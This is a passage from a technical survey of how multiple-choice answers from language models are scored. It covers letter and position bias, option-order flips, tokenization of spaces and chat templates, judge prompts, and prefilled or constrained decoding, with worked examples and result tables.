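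where $P(a)$ is the share of runs that gave answer $a$. If a model picks nitrogen in three orders and oxygen in one, $H$ is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits. The same answer every time gives 0, and four different answers give 2.

RStd and entropy can disagree. A model that guesses at random is right about a quarter of the time whichever letter marks the correct option, so its RStd is close to zero even though its answers keep changing. Entropy measures these changes but doesn't show which letter the model favors.

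### Dividing out the preference for a letter

Option letters normally appear in alphabetical order, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first option. Zheng and colleagues separated the two preferences by testing GPT-3.5 on MMLU. Scrambling the letters, so that B might label the last option, barely changed RStd, from 5.5 to 5.1 points. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option cut RStd to 1.0, so the letters were the main cause of GPT-3.5's bias. Position mattered more in some other models, and removing the letters raised Llama 2 13B's RStd from 7.5 to 9.6. Prompting did little to reduce GPT-3.5's bias. RStd was 6.1 when the prompt warned that the options were in random order and 4.5 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning.

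Their remedy, PriDe (for "debiasing with prior estimation"), treats the probability of a letter as the product of a fixed preference for the letter and a belief about the option beside it. If $o_s(\ell)$ is the option at letter $\ell$ in ordering $s$, the assumption is

$$P_s(\ell)=\frac{\pi(\ell)\,b(o_s(\ell))}{Z_s},$$

where $\pi$ is the preference, or prior, $b$ is the belief and $Z_s$ makes the values sum to one.

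An evaluator first takes a small sample of the questions, say 5%, and puts each one to the model $n$ times, where $n$ is the number of options, rotating them so that each appears once at every letter. The next step is to average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. Every letter has by then held every option once, so the beliefs add the same amount to each average, and any difference between letters must come from the prior:

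$$\pi(\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}_{\ell}\left(\frac1n\sum_{s}\log P_s(\ell)\right).$$

The evaluator averages these priors over the sample to get one prior $\bar\pi$ for the whole benchmark. The evaluator then runs the model only once on each remaining question, divides each letter's probability by $\bar\pi(\ell)$, and picks the letter with the largest result.

Suppose a model answering a two-option question gives A (oxygen) 0.60 and B (nitrogen) 0.40, and when the options are swapped gives A (nitrogen) 0.857 and B (oxygen) 0.143. The odds of A over B are 1.5 and 6, with a geometric mean of 3, so the prior is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Dividing the first pair of probabilities by the prior gives 0.8 and 1.6, which normalize to one third for oxygen and two thirds for nitrogen. First-token scoring picks oxygen in the first order and nitrogen in the second, while PriDe picks nitrogen in both.

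With a 5% sample and four options, PriDe needs an average of 1.15 forward passes per question, compared with four for rotating every question and averaging the probabilities. Across 20 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, PriDe lowered RStd by an average of 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3, while rotating every question lowered RStd by 8.6 and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe can also increase bias when there is little to remove. For example, it raised Llama 2 70B's RStd on MMLU from 4.1 to 5.7.

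PriDe corrects only the balance among the letters. In the invented question from earlier, A, B, C and D had probabilities of 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01. If the prior is 0.4 for C and 0.2 for each other letter, dividing by the prior and rescaling puts A in the lead with 0.375. A is also the most common written answer, but only by luck. PriDe does not use the other 0.90 of the probability, which lay on "Sure" and "I", so the result would be the same if the four letters were a hundred times less probable. Refusals made up 18% of the sampled replies but still get a score of zero.

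### Typos, shuffles and added options

Wang and colleagues tested whether written answers change as easily as the top-ranked letter. They gave MMLU questions to four chat models and told them to reply with a single letter. For each question, they made four versions with typos, four with letters scrambled inside words and four with the order of four words swapped. To keep option order from affecting the comparison, they ran each version with the options in five orders and took the most common answer. They then computed the entropy of these answers across the four versions. In a separate test, they shuffled only the options. In each pair below, the first entropy is for first-token scoring and the second is for written answers.

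| Model | Shuffled options | Typos | Scrambled letters | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.87 / 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.04 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.66 / 0.44 | 0.55 / 0.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.26 |

Text answers were clearly steadier than first-token answers for the three models whose first-token letter and written answer often disagreed. For Mistral, whose two answers disagreed only 10.2% of the time, the choice between them made almost no difference. Reading a later token, to skip a leading space or a repeated "Answer:", helped first-token scoring only slightly. Shuffling the options had the largest effect on every model, though the majority vote will have reduced the effect of the other three perturbations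 and not this one.

Refusals could make the text answers look more consistent than they are, because a model that refuses in every order has an entropy of zero. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, this effect is too small to explain the gap between text and first-token entropy. If the model refused 12% of the questions in every order, in line with the hand-labelled sample, its text entropy on the rest would be 0.77 bits. Its first-token entropy on those same questions would average at least 0.91 bits, because it can't exceed 2 bits on the refused ones.

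The effect was larger when Wang and colleagues added the three extra options described in the previous section. The first-token answer changed on up to nearly 70% of questions in the Llama and Gemma models, far more often than the text answer did. Mistral's answers changed on about 25.5% of questions by either method. Some change is reasonable, since "I do not know" may be the honest choice. But the new options took at most 14.2% of a model's first-token answers, so in the worst case most of the changes must have been between original options.

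They also compared text answers with first-token answers corrected by PriDe. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the text answers had a lower RStd. For Mistral, PriDe did better. The comparison may slightly understate how well PriDe works, because they fitted it separately in each of MMLU's 57 subjects and therefore on fewer questions than its inventors used. It may also overstate the consistency of Llama's text answers, which had an RStd of zero in moral scenarios because the model refused every question. Even so, the result is what one would expect, since PriDe can only change which letter is chosen, and this does little to match the letters to the replies when the replies mostly don't follow the letters.

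### Opinions in ten orders

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so recall is undefined and entropy has to be used instead. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues computed entropy over the ten option orders of each OpinionQA question. Each pair again lists the value for first-token scoring before the value for text.

| Model | Low instruction | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
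| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 / 0.41 | 0.94 / 0.38 | 0.85 / 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 / 0.43 | 0.95 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

The example template, which ended in "Answer: C", raised Llama 2 70B's first-token entropy to 1.25. With this template, the model's top-ranked letter was nearly always C, which stood for a different opinion each time the options were reordered. Text entropy also rose, but only to 0.71.

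Refusals matter much more here than on MMLU. Llama 2 7B has some of the lowest text entropies in the table, but it also refused up to 51.4% of the prompts. If it refused half of the questions in every order, its written answers to the other half would have an entropy of 0.82 under the Low instruction, about the same as Mistral v0.1's. A model that refused every prompt would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score. That score would describe its behaviour accurately but would not be evidence that it holds stable opinions.

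Mixtral is the exception, with first-token answers that vary less than its text answers under all three instructions. Wang and colleagues don't explain why. The text may vary more because it can switch between choosing an option and refusing in the model's own words, which a letter can't do. The lower entropy is a weak reason to prefer Mixtral's letters, because when letter and text differ, no user would read the letter's answer, however consistent it is.

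### Order effects in newer models

Text answers were steadier than letters in most of these tests, but reordering the options still changed some of them, and it changes some of newer models' answers too. Hanna and Feng had four small models from 2024 and 2025 generate answers at temperature zero, once for each rotation of the options. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which a model did not choose the same option in every rotation.

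| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU RStd (points) | ARC-Challenge flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 30.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's answer changed when the options were reordered on more than a fifth of the MMLU questions. The changes didn't favour any letter, so the model had almost no selection bias as measured by RStd. Some of the changes may not be order effects, because hosted models can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero.

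Asking models to reason before answering helped unevenly. GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU fell by 7.2 points and its accuracy rose by 7.3. Llama 3.1 8B gained 6.5 points of accuracy and its RStd dropped to 0.8, but it still changed its answer on 53% of questions.

Option order barely affects stronger models on questions they can answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before and 98.7% after, and only five of its answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 11 for Claude Opus 4 and seven for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores this high left little room for order to matter, so the result is weaker evidence about questions the models find hard.

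The flip rate seems to depend mainly on difficulty. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) studied 41 open models in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, mostly using first-token scoring. Across models and benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). Within a benchmark, flips were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested an extreme case of difficulty by hiding the questions from legal benchmarks and showing only the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then strongly preferred some of the four positions over others, while GPT-5.6 had almost no preference, so the tendency differs between recent models too. Position mattered more than the letters, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. A preference for the last option can also appear in a working system. *PageRecall* (2026)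 reports that its tool for answering questions from research papers chose D on 22 of 50 test questions. A vote between the original order and two others raised accuracy from 84% to 92% by changing four answers.

Wording can matter as much as order. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) ranked 31 recent models on ARC by their generated answers and then varied the prompt. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.98 when numbers replaced the letters, 0.96 when the options were shuffled and 0.93 when the instructions were reworded. On MMLU, rewording the instructions barely changed GPT-5's score (93.8% and 93.7%) but raised Llama 3.1 405B's from 68.9% to 79.4%. The models had to reply in a strict data format, so part of Llama's gain may reflect formatting rather than knowledge.

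### Steady and wrong

Ok and colleagues also worked out what a bias score is made of. Suppose a model answers every question once per rotation of its $K$ options. A question whose answer never changes contributes one choice to each letter, so only questions that flip can make the letter counts uneven. If $F$ is the flip rate, $f(\ell)$ the share of all answers at letter $\ell$ and $g(\ell)$ that share among the flipping questions, then

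$$f(\ell)=\frac{1-F}{K}+F\,g(\ell),\qquad \operatorname{sd}(f)=F\cdot\operatorname{sd}(g).$$

They call $\operatorname{sd}(g)$ the positional skew. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 gets the same score, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.20. RStd, computed over rotations, splits similarly.

This explains why PriDe, on benchmarks with at least three options, reduced the skew toward particular letters by about a third but left the flip rate unchanged. A rival method, which runs each question in one order and its reverse and multiplies each option's two probabilities, removed about a third of the flips. Both methods lowered RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points, so RStd alone doesn't distinguish them. However, the share of model pairs that swapped places in the rankings under some option order stayed at 15.4% with PriDe and fell to 10.6% with the other method.

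The two-order method reduced flips but raised accuracy by only 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. Hanna and Feng tested a more extreme case, in which the model answered without seeing the options and a program picked the option most similar to its answer. The option order couldn't affect the result, so the flip rate was zero, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 81.8% to 46.7%, mostly, it seems, because the free answers used different words from the options.

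A model may choose the correct option consistently without relying on the question. With the legal questions hidden, GPT-5.6 still picked the correct option about half the time, regardless of its position. Shuffling the options can't reveal this problem, because their wording gives away the answer in any order. The alternative score that Cho and colleagues propose addresses the problem more directly, since it is meant to isolate how much the question itself changes each option's probability.

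## How spaces, chat templates and quoted questions shift the scored token

A single space before the answer letter can change which letter ranks first, as can reordering the options. In the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a space before it, is token 423. The model assigns each token its own probability, so an evaluator scoring option D has to choose which one to read.

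### Two tokens for one letter

When a quiz prompt ends with "Answer:", a space and a letter normally come next. The evaluator can end the prompt at the colon and compare " A", " B", " C" and " D", or include the space in the prompt and compare the bare letters. The finished line looks the same either way.

One of the two versions is more common than the other in the model's training data. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that tokenizers conventionally split their training text just before each space, so the tokens they learn can start with a space but not end with one. The model is therefore usually trained on a colon followed by " D", and rarely on a colon, a lone space and then "D".

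*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a space at the end of a prompt can change the next token's probability. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives " one" (token 530) a probability of 0.98 and completes the proverb about the one-eyed man. When the prompt ends with a space, GPT-2 gives "one" (token 505) a probability of 0.0000005, and the greedy continuation begins "ills of the world".

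If $x$ is the prompt up to the colon and ␣ stands for a space, the model can write the answer D by two routes:

$$P(\text{␣D}\mid x)+P(\text{␣}\mid x)\,P(\text{D}\mid x,\text{␣}).$$

An evaluator who ends the prompt at the colon reads only the first term. One who adds the space reads only the last factor, which describes a route the model may almost never take. The choice wouldn't matter if the ratios between the letters' probabilities were the same on both routes, since first-token scoring depends only on how the letters rank. Vieira and colleagues use the term "prompt boundary problem" for cases where the ratios change.

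Evaluators differ on whether to put the space before the answer letter in the prompt or join it to the letter. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) lists Santurkar and colleagues and both studies by Wang and colleagues among those who put it in the prompt, and the original MMLU work and Zheng and colleagues among those who join it to the letter. Hugging Face's evaluation program Lighteval handles the space differently from one dataset to another.

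The argument for scoring the bare letter is that it is the same token as the label in the list of options, where "D." starts a line, and the argument for the joined token, which includes the preceding space, is that the tokenizer produces it from the text "Answer: D". *OLMES* gets both advantages by also putting a space before each label in the list, so the label and the answer are the same token.

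### Fifteen models with and without the space

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested both conventions on six datasets with 15 open models of 2.7 to 72 billion parameters. For the instruction-tuned models, they prefilled the assistant's reply with "Answer:" so that openers such as "Sure" could not interfere. On MMLU, the joined token raised every model's accuracy, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of the 15. The last two columns of this selection give the calibration error, explained below.

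| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | Calibration error, "D" | Calibration error, " D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43% | 57.77% | 20.34 | 20.36 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 23.65% | 24.39% | 12.00 | 4.05 |

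Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads the 15 models with bare letters, but Qwen 2.5 72B leads with joined tokens. Only 0.4 points separated the two with bare letters, so a small effect was enough to swap them. The effect can be much larger on other datasets. The joined token raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score by 11.7 points on HellaSwag, though by only 0.2 on ARC-Challenge.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the MMLU gain from joining the space to the answer letter persisted with five solved examples in the prompt and in five other languages, reaching 4.3 points in Chinese. It shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points when the model reasoned before answering. Shuffling the options affected accuracy less than joining the space did. Over six orders, accuracy with bare letters stayed between 61.1% and 62.1%, while joining the space added at least 1.5 points in each. Printing the options before the question lowered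 accuracy by about 16 points, whether or not the space was joined to the letter.

The joined token, which combines the space and the letter, more likely does better because models have learned to expect it after a colon. Its advantage does not seem to come from matching the label in the list. In the standard prompt, the bare letter matches the list and still does worse. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put a space before each listed label so that the joined token matched instead, its advantage fell from 2.5 points to 1.4.

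### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the questions to which it assigns 70% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. An evaluator sorts the questions into $M$ bins by the model's confidence in its chosen answer, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\operatorname{acc}(B_m)-\operatorname{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

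where $B_m$ is the set of questions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.90 on 60 questions and gets 45 right, and an average of 0.50 on another 40 and gets 22 right. Its accuracies are 0.75 and 0.55, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration error with ten bins, using the renormalised probability of the top letter as the confidence. Scoring the space and letter as one token lowered the error for 12 of the 15 models on MMLU, and cut it to a fifth for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct became less well calibrated, even though its accuracy rose slightly.

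Instruction tuning made a bigger difference than the space. In all four pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model had the larger calibration error. With the joined token, Gemma 3 4B's error rose from 1.7 to 20.4. The tuned models had a chat prompt, so the format may account for part of the rise. A low ECE doesn't show that a model knows the answers. GPT-Neo scores about as well as guessing, and a model that guessed with a confidence of 0.25 every time would have an error close to zero.

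### After a chat template

The token that joins a space to the answer letter is the right one to score after a colon, but a chat template usually puts something else before the reply. EleutherAI's harness normally separates the prompt and answer with one space, and Biderman and colleagues describe how it moves any space at the end of the prompt into the answer string. According to EleutherAI's documentation, when the user applies a chat template, the harness drops that space and scores the bare answer, on the assumption that the template handles spacing.

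For Qwen3 models this is correct, because their template ends in a line break and the model begins its reply with a bare letter. Guo and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer 240 exam questions from short notes, and scored both the bare letters and the letters with a space. Median option mass was essentially 1 for the four bare letters and below one hundred-billionth for the four spaced ones, none of which was the most probable token on any question. Yet both versions picked the same option on 96% of questions, so the ranking mostly survived even though the model would never have written the spaced letters. Accuracy was 72.1% with the bare letters and 69.6% with the spaced ones.

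Other chat templates, including those of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 and Falcon 7B Instruct, end without a space or line break. The model then often generates the missing space as its first token, so a scorer that looks for a bare answer at that position finds almost no probability on it.

The answer can come even later if a model tends to write other tokens first. When Wang and colleagues asked for a single letter in *Look at the Text*, the Llama 2 chat models always began with a space token, so the letter could come second at the earliest. Gemma 7B usually repeated "Answer:" and gave its letter as the third token. It scored 30.2% on MMLU when graded by its first token and 50.8% when graded by its text. Scoring a later token instead helped only slightly, and a fixed position fails when a reply doesn't follow the usual pattern. If Gemma begins directly with "C", for example, the third token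 comes after its answer.

### Options that begin with the same token

First-token scoring can't distinguish two options that start with the same token. Qwen3 models write numbers one digit at a time, so "10" and "15" both start with "1" and get the same score.

Adding a space before each option can accidentally make all the options start with the same token. G-Eval uses a language model to rate summaries from 1 to 5, and one of its prompts ends with "Coherence:". Guo and colleagues found that, after this prompt, the five bare digits had a median mass of about 0.00001 on Qwen3-4B. Putting a space before each digit raised the median to 0.99, but that model's tokenizer splits " 1" into a lone space and a "1", so all five options start with the space and every summary gets the same score. The same happened with all seven models they tested and all four qualities that G-Eval rates, so the scores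 could not be correlated with human ratings.

Putting the space in the prompt and scoring each option in full makes the options distinct again. Agreement with human raters was then higher than with G-Eval's bare digits in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and quality, and lower in the other nine. The problem doesn't arise with every vocabulary. GPT-2's, for example, has a separate single token for each option from " 1" to " 5".

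Two programming errors can hide this problem. The first is to add up the options' first-token probabilities when the options share the same first token. In one of the tests by Guo and colleagues, this gave an impossible total probability of 4.99, when the true option mass was 0.997. The second is to encode each option on its own rather than as a continuation of the prompt. Some tokenizers put a start-of-word marker before any string encoded alone. With Mistral, this error gave an option mass of 0.45, which was the probability of the marker. The mass of the actual options was about 0.000004.

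### When the prompt contains another question

Even with the right tokens, a scorer can read a position where the model is answering a different question. Guo and colleagues found this in a forecasting task. The model sees a short note about a passage, along with a multiple-choice question on that passage. It forecasts how many of 100 readers who had only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quotes the full question, including its last line, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D.", before the request for a forecast.

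In the extreme case mentioned earlier, the note stated the right answer, A. Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on "A" and about five trillionths on the five numbers together. When it wrote freely, it produced "A" and then "50" on the next line. The model had answered the quoted question first and given its forecast second, but the scorer measured the forecast at the first position.

The table covers 64 questions, each with the same note. For the last column, Guo and colleagues began the reply with the answer stem "Out of 100 such readers, about".

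| Model | Median option mass | First token is an answer letter | Median option mass after the stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | $2.7\times10^{-15}$ | 98% | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | $8.1\times10^{-14}$ | 95% | 0.9995 |
| Qwen3-14B | $1.4\times10^{-8}$ | 97% | 0.99999 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.004 | 55% | 0.999 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.0006 | 98% | 0.93 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.39 | 72% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | $3.5\times10^{-6}$ | 47% | 0.99 |
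| Falcon 7B | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.53 |

In a separate test of Qwen3-4B with 60 notes about unrelated passages, a letter still came first 58 times, so the models were not just copying an answer from the note.

Deleting the line that asks for A, B, C or D stopped the 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 models from putting a letter first, and cut the rate to 2% on SmolLM2 and Mistral. When only the list of choices was deleted, the three smaller Qwen3 models still put a letter first on 67% to 89% of questions, so the quoted instruction was the main cause of their letter-first answers. Without that instruction, Phi-3 still put a letter first on half the questions until the choices were also deleted.

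The space was also missing for Mistral and Falcon. Adding it, with the quoted instruction still in place, reduced the number of questions on which Mistral began with an answer letter from 30 of 64 to one, and it began with a digit on the other 63. Phi-3's five numbers all began with the same token until the stem changed the end of the prompt, so its first mass in the table could not have distinguished the forecasts, however high it was.

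Explaining the situation to the model worked less well than the stem. When Guo and colleagues added a sentence stating that the letter instruction was for the readers, the median option mass stayed below one half on all eight models. A second sentence, "Your task is to forecast their number of correct answers," raised it above one half on three of them. With either of two completely rewritten prompts, all eight models began with an answer letter on fewer than half the questions. But with each prompt, three models still had a median option mass below one half, mostly because of missing spaces or shared tokens.

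### Did the repaired forecasts predict anything?

A high option mass doesn't make a forecast good. To test the forecasts themselves, Guo and colleagues used the set-up described earlier, in which a model answers exam questions from its own notes on 240 passages, and had each model forecast its own success as the reader. They turned the five probabilities into one forecast between 0.1 and 0.9 by renormalising them and taking the weighted average:

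$$f=\sum_{o\in\{10,30,50,70,90\}}\frac{o}{100}\,q(o).$$

They then measured how well the forecasts ranked the passages, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen passage on which the reader succeeded has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one on which it failed, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(f_{+}>f_{-})+\tfrac12P(f_{+}=f_{-}).$$

AUC is 0.5 for random forecasts and 1 for a perfect ranking. Qwen3-4B's reader succeeded on 160 passages and failed on 80, which makes 12,800 pairs of one success and one failure. The AUC of 0.628 after the stem means about 8,000 of those pairs were in the right order.

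The average AUC for the 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen3 models was 0.4929 at the original position, no better than chance, and 0.6152 after the stem. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.04 to 0.20. Qwen3-14B's gain alone was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which tended to open with prose instead of an answer letter, had an AUC of 0.523 at the original position and 0.604 after the stem.

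AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. The Brier score also depends on their size, since it is the average of $(f-y)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the reader was right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. The Qwen3 average was 0.475 at the original position, where the most probable number was usually 10 although the readers were right about two times in three. The stem lowered the average to 0.254, a large improvement but still slightly worse than a constant 0.5. Always forecasting each model's true success rate would have scored 0.215.

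Deleting the quoted instruction raised the Qwen3 models' option mass above 0.9998, as the stem did, but their average AUC reached only 0.565. So two prompts can both give high option mass and still produce forecasts of different quality. The wording of the stem mattered little, since the single word "Number:" did about as well as the full phrase. The numbers the models wrote in free text ranked the passages worse than the scores after the stem, partly because they hardly varied. Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages.

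### Judges that answer the question they are grading

Ordinary benchmarks are mostly free of this fault. Guo and colleagues searched 8,412 tasks in EleutherAI's harness that score a fixed set of answers, and found none that quotes a question with its own answer instruction before asking a different question. But evaluators also use language models as judges, and a judge's prompt has to quote the material being graded. The fault also appears in a widely used measure of a model's confidence in its own answers.

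OpenCompass, another evaluation program, has 27 judge configurations that quote a lettered question. They take the first "A" or "B" in the judge's output as its verdict, where A means the candidate answer is correct and B means it is incorrect. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the judge, Guo and colleagues reordered the options in 500 pairs of questions and candidate answers. The judge gave the wrong verdict 44 times when the right answer to the quoted question had that verdict's letter, and once when they moved the right answer to C or D. Every reply in the original order looked like a valid verdict, so a count of invalid outputs would have missed the errors.

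### The letter the scorer read and the one the model wrote

In Wang's medical vision-language audit, described earlier, the scorer looked for the right letter but used the wrong token for it, and its choice differed from the written answer on 906 of 1,500 questions. In one reply, the model wrote token 27 (the tag's opening bracket), token 9217 ("answer") and token 23465 (">A"), while the scorer looked for "A" after a separate ">" token.

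The bracket causes the same fault as the space after "Answer:". This fault is common wherever punctuation is dense. With six of the seven tokenizers that Xu and colleagues examined, at least half of the punctuation marks in computer code ended inside a longer token. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, up to a quarter of word boundaries fell inside a token. They also asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them its first words, stopping at a natural boundary that fell inside a token. Accuracy dropped by 60% to 95% compared with stopping at a token boundary, and larger models did no better.

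When Wang replaced each picture in the medical audit with an unrelated one, disagreement was 66.7%, which fell between the rates with the right picture and with no picture. Wang had also trained one version of the model to improve these scores, so the error affected the training as well as the measurement. On the corrected scores, that version did slightly worse than an ordinarily trained one.

The corrected scores had a smaller flaw. In 473 of the 13,500 recorded replies, the written answer tied with another option, and a program that broke ties alphabetically would have recorded that option instead.

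### Six checks

Guo and colleagues recommend that evaluators run these checks before using a score of this kind:

1. Compute the option mass where the score is read, and treat a median under 0.5 as a warning.
2. Look up the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. An answer letter where the prompt asks for a number suggests that the model is answering a quoted question.
3. Let the model write on from the scored position and read the result, which shows what that first token was for.
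4. Encode each option as a continuation of the full prompt, and confirm that the options start with different tokens.
5. Inspect the last characters of the prompt after applying the chat template, and test whether a space is missing.
6. Try an answer stem, repeat the other checks at the new position, and test again whether the score predicts what it is supposed to predict.

An evaluator short of time could start with the fourth check, because the option mass means little if the options share a token. That check would also have exposed the error in the medical audit, provided the evaluator compared the tokens of the prompt with those of the prompt plus an answer. Adding "A" to the opening tag replaces the tag's last token with ">A", so the prompt's tokens no longer match the start of the longer sequence. The program that Guo and colleagues used reports no option mass when this happens.

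The full set requires the probabilities of chosen tokens at a chosen position. If a company withholds these probabilities, an evaluator can still read what the model writes.

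## Prefilling the reply and restricting the vocabulary

First-token scoring can fail badly on a model that knows the answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model got 77.2% right when it generated its answers, but only 21.1% (below chance) when Verma scored the letters at the start of its chat reply. The same comparison gave a gap of 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for Mistral 7B. To get a usable letter at the scored position, an evaluator can ask the model for one, write the start of its reply, or forbid all tokens except the answer letters.

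### Three changes to one question

In the invented question from earlier, the model opens with "Sure" 70% of the time. An instruction adds a line to the prompt, such as "Answer only with A, B, C or D." Prefilling starts the reply with an answer stem, such as "The correct option is:", and the model continues as if it had written those words. Restricted decoding sets the probability of every token except the four letters to zero and rescales the letters' probabilities, without changing the text.

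| Next token | No change | With an instruction | After a stem | Restricted to letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The numbers in the instruction and stem columns are invented, but the last column is calculated from the first. With the instruction, the greedy reply still begins with "Sure". After the stem, it begins with A, the answer in most of the model's free replies, and under the restriction it begins with C.

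First-token scoring also picks C, because it is defined as choosing the most probable of the four letters, and greedy decoding restricted to those letters does the same. If an evaluator switches from scoring letters to generating a restricted letter, the mismatch rate will therefore fall to zero, but only because the model can no longer write a reply that differs from the first-token choice.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write out the rule for answers of any length. If $V_C$ is the set of tokens permitted after the text so far, then at each step

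$$P_C(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[y_t\in V_C]}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{v\in V_C}P(v\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

When the permitted tokens are the option letters, $Z_1$ is the option mass. The rule discards it, as renormalisation does.

Restricting the vocabulary can also distort the probabilities of longer answers, because the program masks one token at a time without looking ahead. Suppose the permitted answers are "Nitrogen", a single token with probability 0.20, and "Carbon dioxide", whose first token has probability 0.30, and that the model would follow "Carbon" with "dioxide" only 10% of the time. Without the restriction, the model writes "Carbon dioxide" with probability 0.03. Under the restriction, "Carbon" has probability 0.60 at the first step and "dioxide" is then the only permitted continuation, so the model writes "Carbon dioxide" with probability 0.60 and "Nitrogen"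 with probability 0.40. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, contrast this with the model's true distribution over permitted answers, which here would give "Nitrogen" 0.87. For a short list of options, an evaluator can compute that distribution exactly by sequence scoring with raw probabilities. Masking and sequence scoring give the same result when the options are single-token letters.

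### One stem, eight models

Cappelletti and colleagues ran the most thorough test of prefilling on multiple-choice questions. They used eight open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 13 benchmarks, one of which they split into easy and hard parts, giving 14 sets of results. They began each reply with the stem "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and scored the letters directly after it. The table shows how much the stem and the earlier "Please answer only with" instruction each changed accuracy relative to ordinary first-token scoring, averaged over the 14 sets. The last two columns give the share of MMLU questions on which the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an option label.

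| Model | Instruction (points) | Stem (points) | Label first, no stem | Label first, after stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +23.1 | +25.9 | 0% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 7B | +8.0 | +14.9 | 0% | 56.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | +3.7 | +7.3 | 10.7% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.8 | +6.0 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
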